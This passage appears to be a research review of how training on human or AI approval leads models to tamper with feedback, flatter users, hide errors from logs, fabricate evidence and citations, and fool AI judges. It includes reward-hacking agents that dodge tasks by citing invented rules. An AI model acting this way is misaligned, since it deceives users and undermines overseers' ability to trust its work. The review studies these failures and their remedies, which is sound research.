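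Another commenter asked what would happen if an AI began to seek approval from its own copies instead of from people. Byrnes had discussed Approval Reward earlier in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), where a reader doubted that it would be a safe motive for advanced AI. The reader suggested that in humans the judge is about as robust as whatever generates the behavior, which makes the judge hard to game. That balance isn't guaranteed in a machine whose planning improves faster than its model of the evaluator.

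Real ratings could supply the missing correction, but they also let the agent influence its model of the evaluator. Suppose the homeowner rates each finished job and the agent updates its model of her. She gives the painted wall 0.9 because she mistakenly thinks the pipe is sound, so the updated model predicts 0.9 for painting. The next time the model is used to predict her "present" judgment, the agent's earlier deception will have influenced the prediction.

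### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to collect ratings without rewarding the agent for actions that distort them. They explain it by comparison with a simpler scheme, in which the agent sends a supervisor a text description of each action and receives a score before acting. Carrying out the action then comes too late to affect its own score. But the agent has to wait for a person at every step, which the paper considers impractical. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without the wait:

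1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
3. It independently draws a second action k from the same policy and asks the supervisor to rate k in the original situation.
4. It receives the supervisor's rating of k, plus any distortion that carrying out a has caused.
5. Training adjusts the probability of k according to this rating.

The agent observes the rating δ(k) + c(a), where δ(k) is the supervisor's approval of the queried action k and c(a) is the distortion from the executed action a. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average distortion is the same for every k. It therefore doesn't change one query's advantage over another, and it drops out of the expected training update.

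Suppose the agent can either repair the pipe or pour the homeowner champagne, which adds 0.5 to whatever she rates next. Her undistorted ratings are 0.7 for the repair and 0.4 for the champagne. If she rates what the agent has just done, the champagne gets 0.9 and beats the repair. Under decoupled approval, she rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent took. If the agent does each half the time, the champagne adds an average of 0.25 to her rating of either action. The repair then averages 0.95 and the champagne 0.65, which is the same 0.3 gap as in her undistorted ratings.

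Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks records its feedback. The agent can change the recorded feedback by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10.

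| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

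With both Q-learning and policy gradient, two common training algorithms, optimizing only immediate approval accounted for most of the fall in tampering, and decoupling reduced it further. The ordinary approval agents tampered when their route to the apples brought them to a block, but they did not seek one out. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which often got past the detector. The lowest tampering rate, 6%, matches that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

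The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it rated actions without reading any argument for them. The experiments therefore tested influence through the agent's actions in the world, but not whether an agent can persuade its supervisor to rate an action highly.

The proof assumes that an executed action shifts every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. Their counterexample is a self-aggrandizing action, which raises the ratings only of queries about itself. Suppose a freshly painted wall convinces the homeowner that paint cures damp, so her rating of painting rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If the agent paints with probability p, a query about painting gets an average rating of 0.1 + 0.8p, which exceeds the repair's 0.7 only when p is above 75%. The researchers suspect that the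 method can still avoid tampering if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such actions at each step, though the homeowner's false belief might outlast the step that caused it.

A persuasive proposal can get a higher rating even if the agent has never painted a wall. If the phrase "restore the finish" leads the homeowner to rate painting 0.8 instead of 0.1, the query gets a rating of 0.8 whatever the agent has just done. Independent sampling cannot cancel this error, because the error comes from k itself. Training then makes the agent more likely both to propose painting and to do it, since it draws proposals and actions from the same policy. Uesato and colleagues leave how to obtain accurate approval to future work. They add that decoupling may make accurate ratings harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of actions the agent did not take.

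## Flattery and agreement

A user tells an AI assistant that sugar makes children hyperactive and asks for a comment. The assistant could explain why this is probably false, or it could agree warmly and add plausible detail. If raters choose the agreeing reply even slightly more often, training on their choices can make agreement much more common.

### What raters preferred in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants of the time: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They gave them four tasks:

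- The assistant commented on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. It was more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it.
- The assistant answered a question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- The user suggested an answer while admitting to being unsure. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.
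- The user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, even though they could identify the real poet when asked.

Changing an answer is sometimes correct, because a user's opinion can be evidence. If an assistant thinks answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%, and a user who is right 80% of the time picks B, the assistant should raise B to about 73%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple rule for how much a model should defer. But "Are you sure?" provides very little evidence, and the assistants sometimes changed their answers even after saying they were highly confident.

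To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the data Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which reply people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. So the raters did not generally prefer flattery to truth, but when two replies were equally accurate, they tended to favour the one that agreed with the user.

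The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive replies that agreed with them to replies that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing replies did not flatter them. They had no internet access, and they preferred agreeing replies either because the replies were convincing or because they shared the mistake.

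Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score, the assistant deferred less to users' suggested answers and repeated their misattributions of poems less often. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, it gave more biased feedback and repeated the misattributions more often.

### How optimization amplifies a small preference

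Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement and when it reduces it. Developers usually train a model for high reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of reply y and r(y) is its reward, the ideal result of this training is

π(y) = π₀(y) e^{βr(y)} / Z,

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

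In the simplest case, a user states something false and the model has only two possible replies. It agrees with probability p, for a reward of r₁, or corrects the user, for a reward of r₀. After training it agrees with probability p′, and the paper's formula becomes

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(e^{βr₁} − e^{βr₀}) / Z.

Training increases agreement exactly when r₁, the reward for agreeing, is larger than r₀, the reward for not agreeing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn raters' comparisons into rewards, the gap r₁ − r₀ is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. If 60% of raters prefer it, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 when β is 1, and by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, when β is 5.

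For a model that originally agrees with the false claim 30% of the time, this gives:

| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% |

A 60–40 split among raters in favor of agreement is enough to produce a model that agrees with the false claim three times out of four. The effect is limited when the original model is nearly certain, because it depends on the factor p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of agreeing. If the original model agreed in only one of a thousand replies, hard training with the same raters would still leave it agreeing less than 1% of the time.

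With more than two replies, training can reduce agreement even if raters prefer it in most comparisons, because the reward model averages log-odds instead of counting wins. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time over each of nine corrections, but a tenth correction might be so clear that they prefer it to the agreeing reply 99% of the time. Agreement would win 54% of all comparisons, but corrections would have the higher average reward, so training would reduce agreement. A few excellent corrections in the training data can therefore do a lot to reduce agreement.

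Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This helps explain the mixed results of 2023, since the same reward model can encourage flattery on one kind of question and discourage it on another.

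Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, a penalty on replies that endorse a false claim. In the 60–40 example, a penalty of 0.41 points is just enough to cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at its original 30%. Applying the penalty requires someone who knows which of the user's claims are false and a detector that can recognize agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors, which training may exploit.

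### Agreement before preference training

The formula takes the original 30% as given, but several researchers argue that it accounts for most sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training. Each began as a base model trained only to predict text. Developers then trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and afterwards on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

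Yang and colleagues used three tests to measure how often each model dropped a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and validated people asking for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, every model scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the personal-advice test, OLMo 3 went from 53% as a base model to 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. Its agreement with users' opinions rose most in a later stage, from 82% to 94%, although that stage rewards answers that can be checked automatically.

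This is good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence that raters' preferences were not the main source, because other AI models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so the answers could have passed on a tendency to agree. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. They also found that in all three families the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more than the rejected answers did, which is the bias one would expect from the 2023 data.

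In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think that earlier studies disagree partly because they count different things. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. For each question they measured the model's lead (how strongly it favoured its own answer over the one a user would suggest) and the push (how much the suggestion reduced that lead). The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 1.5 can therefore switch a model with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 2, even though the user influenced both equally. Training tends to increase the lead, so a trained model can look less sycophantic than its base model without being any less influenced.

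Measured this way, deferring to claims in a question and giving way to a user's objection have different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source, which is often sensible. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, whereas every model with further training gave way more often. When the user also named another answer, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as weakly held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up weakly held answers more readily.

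Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their pressure test, where the base models scored highest, between 59% and 78%. But their simulated user also offered reasons and citations, and another AI model graded the free-form replies, so the two tests measured different kinds of giving way. There may be more kinds. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the text told them apart just 57.8% of the time, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from its fourteenth layer onward. One mode can therefore get worse while another improves, without a single sycophancy score showing it.

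### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

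Adding user ratings to the training signal can favor flattery even if nobody decides to reward it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.5, while users rate them 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two replies score the same when user ratings make up 40%, and above that the flattering reply scores higher.

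Thumbs ratings may also be unusually biased towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because a reply that agrees with the user then agrees with the rater. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are usually judging replies to their own prompts, whereas the crowd-workers in the 2023 study were judging replies to somebody else's misconception.

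The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI writes that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

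OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, and a model that had learned to please users would do well on both.

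In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its longer account, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to the release process and an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Most of these measures make it more likely that someone will notice a flattering model before release, but they do less to address why training produced one. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

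### What flattering advice does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people rate flattering responses higher, even when the flattery makes their judgment worse. This makes user ratings less safe as a training signal.

The researchers first compared 11 AI models with people. In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included lying and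 forging a signature.

The study's best-known figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. Stanford University (2026) explains that this figure covers both the advice questions and the Reddit posts, so it appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. The rates also exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which left only about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for a typical model. Endorsing someone's plan is often right, as Cheng and colleagues accept, so the Reddit posts are stronger evidence.

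They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

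Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure. This hardly matters for training, because raters also compare agreeing replies with critical ones, and they give the agreeing replies higher scores.

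### Newer models

Developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but included a caveat about discouraging "wet blanket" responses. If a developer penalizes agreement too heavily, the model can end up finding fault with good plans, which makes it no more accurate than a sycophantic one.

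Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports on a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user. Ease of detection may explain the difference. Anyone can look up a reference and find that it does not exist, but a user who has just been told they are right has little reason to check.

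## False answers that look right to the evaluator

Flattery depends on the evaluator having an opinion to agree with. Without one, she can still approve a wrong answer if she doesn't have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct, even when nobody intends this.

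### The 2024 experiments

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures what developers want, such as whether a program works, and may require experts with unlimited time. The human reward is one person's judgment made in limited time. The training reward is an inexpensive automatic substitute for that judgment, usually a reward model. A model that learns to exploit the substitute's errors may also mislead people who make the same errors.

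In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama 2 on this task with two different reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its benchmark tests, 34 on average. In a pilot study, people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers based the training reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

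Thirty-five readers and ten students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
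| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The second row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise comes from more convincing wrong answers. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators had not become careless. When the researchers trained on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

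The trained models made their errors harder to notice. On the reading task, the model invented evidence before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. One evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version sometimes started with one and ended up defending the other. Programs written after training were more tangled, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code, and wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

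Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is guessing, at spotting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when it saw a trigger. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets this as a failure to transfer from one task to another, which leaves open whether the model has some internal sign of its errors. For developers, this means that a detector's success on planted flaws is poor evidence that it will catch flaws that training has selected for.

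### What survives the criticism

While trying to build on the study, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. On the reading task, neither reward model saw the passage during training, so neither could score answers for correctness. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which they estimated was too little to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The original model's accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The model had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by making its answers sound right.

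The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the whole passage. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately left information out of the reward model's input, because people in a hurry can't check long texts either. Their paper did not mention this omission and presented the training as standard. The evaluators in the human study also had the passage, which weakens the defence, because the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for.

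The human study's finding that people approved many more wrong answers after the model's training still stands. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that study, and they found no fault in how it counted verdicts. But the reading experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the increase. Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with the general reward model, but the task-specific one had the same blind spot.

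The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the training reward was based on actually running the programs, and nobody has shown that the effect disappears when the limits are removed.

The critics also ran their newer setup with the shortened passages restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance, and they concluded that there was no reward hacking because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. That test would miss a model that keeps guessing while its arguments become more persuasive, so only another human study could settle whether reward hacking occurred.

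Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that it has led to deception in products trained on their users' ratings. They question how often this happens when developers use paid annotators. Their rerun fits the earlier calculation about the tenant's deposit, where deception raised the score most when honest answers scored poorly. In the rerun, the model had the whole passage, so it was able to earn a high score by finding the right answer.

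### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of a common problem. When an assistant searches the web or runs commands, its user typically sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by the value she expects it to have. Training then favors whatever looks best to her. The difference between apparent and true value is the error e(a) from the earlier equation.

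They define two ways in which the agent can go wrong, compared with the truly best policy:

- In **deceptive inflation**, the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates its work by more.
- In **overjustification**, the agent does less valuable work in order to stop her underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

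They prove that when the best policy and the best-looking policy differ, the best-looking one must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

In one example, an assistant has two pieces of software to install, and the user sees only a log. The first installation is worth 1 point. The assistant can then stop or try the second, which brings the total to 11 if it works and −4 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure brings the total to −5.

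Suppose the log mentions only the first installation. Either the assistant stopped there, or it tried the second and hid the failure. If the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is q, she values this log at

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q.

The user values a visible failure at −4. Let q be the probability she assigns to a silent log concealing a failure. Hiding a failure looks better to her than showing it whenever q is below 5/6, or about 83%, so she can think a silent log probably conceals a failure and still reward the assistant for concealing it.

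The table compares the assistant's options after the first installation. In the first case, the second installation works half the time and q is 50%. In the second case, it works only 10% of the time and the user is much more suspicious, with q at 90%.

| Assistant's choice | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
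| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should attempt the installation and show any errors, but hiding them, which is called deceptive inflation, looks better to the user. In the second case, the assistant should stop, but stopping looks terrible to the user, who suspects a hidden failure. Training therefore produces overjustification, in which the assistant attempts an installation that is likely to fail and shows the errors to prove that it is hiding nothing.

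Telling evaluators to be more suspicious can replace one fault with the other. Lang and colleagues show that if the second installation has some chance of working, but less than one in three, no level of suspicion leads training to the right choice. Trying quietly always looks better than stopping, because it sometimes succeeds and, when it fails, leaves the same log as stopping.

The discrepancy would vanish if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, since she would then know how often a silent log meant failure. A more practical remedy is to build her limited view into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behavior, and it produced the best behavior in three. But developers would have to know what each evaluator believes about the things she can't see. Even then, her ratings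 may fit several sets of preferences. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her ratings of that log can't show which she prefers.

The researchers also suggest combining easy partial checks with some laborious complete ones, or letting the evaluator question the agent about what she missed. Questions help only if the agent answers honestly, and scoring it on how good its answers sound would again reward false answers that seem right.

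### Indifference to truth

A model that tells people what earns a high rating need not be confused about the facts. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measurement. They ask a model a multiple-choice question to estimate the probability it assigns to a statement, then check whether it asserts the statement when talking to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

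BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probabilities and the assertions.

Suppose a model gives two statements a 90% chance of being true and two others a 10% chance. If it asserts only the two likely statements, the index is 0. If it also asserts one of the unlikely ones, the index is 0.42. If it asserts one likely statement and one unlikely one, its assertions are uncorrelated with its estimates and the index is 1. A model that consistently lies, asserting only the two unlikely statements, also gets 0, because lying reliably requires keeping track of the truth.

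Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. In tests where Llama 3 acted as a shopping assistant before RLHF, it claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted in 20.9% of cases where it had no information about the feature, and in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing. After RLHF, it did so in 84.5% and 67.9% of these cases. The probabilities the model assigned changed much less than its claims did, so the main change was that its claims stopped matching those probabilities.

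Paltering became more common and more harmful after RLHF. It means misleading someone with true statements, such as advertising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. Before RLHF, paltering lowered the value of customers' choices by 0.49 on the researchers' scale, about as much as unsupported claims did. After RLHF, the reduction from paltering grew to 0.89, while the effect of unsupported claims hardly changed.

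These large effects come from shopping tests of models rewarded for satisfying customers. Paltering rose by 57.8% in those tests, but by only about 8% across a hundred other assistant roles and 4% on political questions. The paltering labels are also uncertain. An AI model assigned them, and although it usually matched the majority of human raters, the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The figures for false claims about products are more reliable, because the researchers controlled what information the assistant had.

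Evidence on invented citations supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Naboulsi asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations made the trained models fabricate far more, and longer answers did not fully explain the increase. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated answers on features such as the number of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

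One would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. A model that has simply learned to follow instructions might also supply citations on request, whether or not it knows any. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

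### AI evaluators and presentation

Developers increasingly use AI models as evaluators. These models don't get tired or run out of time after three minutes, but an answer's wording still affects the scores they give. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 AI evaluators gave inflated scores to incorrect maths solutions that contained persuasive language, such as flattery or appeals to authority.

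An agent can mislead an evaluator with an ordinary explanation, without special rhetoric. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI evaluators whether answers to questions about images were correct, changing only the explanation that came with each answer. With no explanation, the evaluators rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. An ordinary explanation reduced this to 29.7%, and arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques reduced it to 29.9%. Empty text that looked like an explanation did not have this effect, so the explanation had to support the particular answer.

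Explanations also made the evaluators reject fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Their overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two percentage points, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would barely notice. The evaluators had become more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, but their ability to tell them apart did not clearly change.

That shift can determine whether an agent in training gets more reward from honesty or deception. In the earlier example, a flawed answer gets a reward of 0.8 if the evaluator misses the flaw and 0 if she catches it. If the best honest answer gets 0.5, deception has the higher expected reward when the chance of detection is below 37.5%. The average evaluator catches 42% of wrong answers, but adding a plausible explanation lowers that to 30%, which is low enough to favor deception.

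The effect averaged about 20 points among open models, but two proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Luna was still misled on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues also tried warning the evaluators and having them solve the problem first, but neither helped reliably.

False claims can also be more convincing when their source seems authoritative. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) covers AI systems that search for information and write reports. These systems adopted false conclusions 61.0% of the time when the misleading material came from a high-authority source, compared with 46.2% for a low-authority one. Format had a larger effect, with the systems adopting 61.0% of false conclusions presented as research papers and 37.5% of those presented as posts. The paper doesn't cover evaluators, but an evaluator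 that looks things up could have the same weakness.

All these experiments used fixed texts. Training tests an evaluator harder, because the agent can keep trying until it finds answers that score well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against AI evaluators, some of which reasoned before giving a score while others scored immediately. They checked the results with a stronger evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, which had also supplied the training data for the other evaluators.

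Agents trained against evaluators that scored immediately kept earning higher training scores, while their scores from the stronger evaluator eventually fell. A developer with access to a better evaluator can detect this familiar pattern of reward hacking. Both scores rose for agents trained against evaluators that reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that these agents had learned to avoid the task and justify this with invented rules and favorable assessments of their own answers, and that the stronger evaluator accepted these justifications.

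GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, also overrated the agents' outputs. On a public creative writing test scored by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter agent beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much more capable models. Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in early trials and added a rule against them to the stronger evaluator's instructions, but the agents still produced outputs that it overrated.

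## Manipulation learned from users' ratings within one or two turns

When users rate their own conversations, an agent can adapt its tactics to each user based on what she has told it about what she wants and how she feels. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns from such ratings. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns and was a separate episode with a new simulated user. Nothing the model did in one conversation could earn it a reward in a later one, so long-term planning cannot explain the manipulation they found.

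### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. A language model also played the users. In most settings this was the same Llama model, and in one it was GPT-4o-mini. Training repeated four steps:

1. The current model replies in a batch of new conversations.
2. The simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the average is the conversation's score.
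3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. A batch of 160 therefore gives ten of each.
4. Training makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.

The last step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), because companies usually get only a thumbs up or down on a single answer from users. KTO can learn from such separate good and bad examples and doesn't need paired comparisons. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

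The training loop can produce harmful behavior even if every reply in the first batch is acceptable. If users want approval for a bad habit, the top-rated sixteenth of those replies will be slightly more indulgent than the rest. Training on them makes that degree of indulgence normal, and the next batch will contain replies that are more indulgent still. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds and became steadily more extreme, although the model could discover new tactics only through random variation in its replies.

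### Four settings

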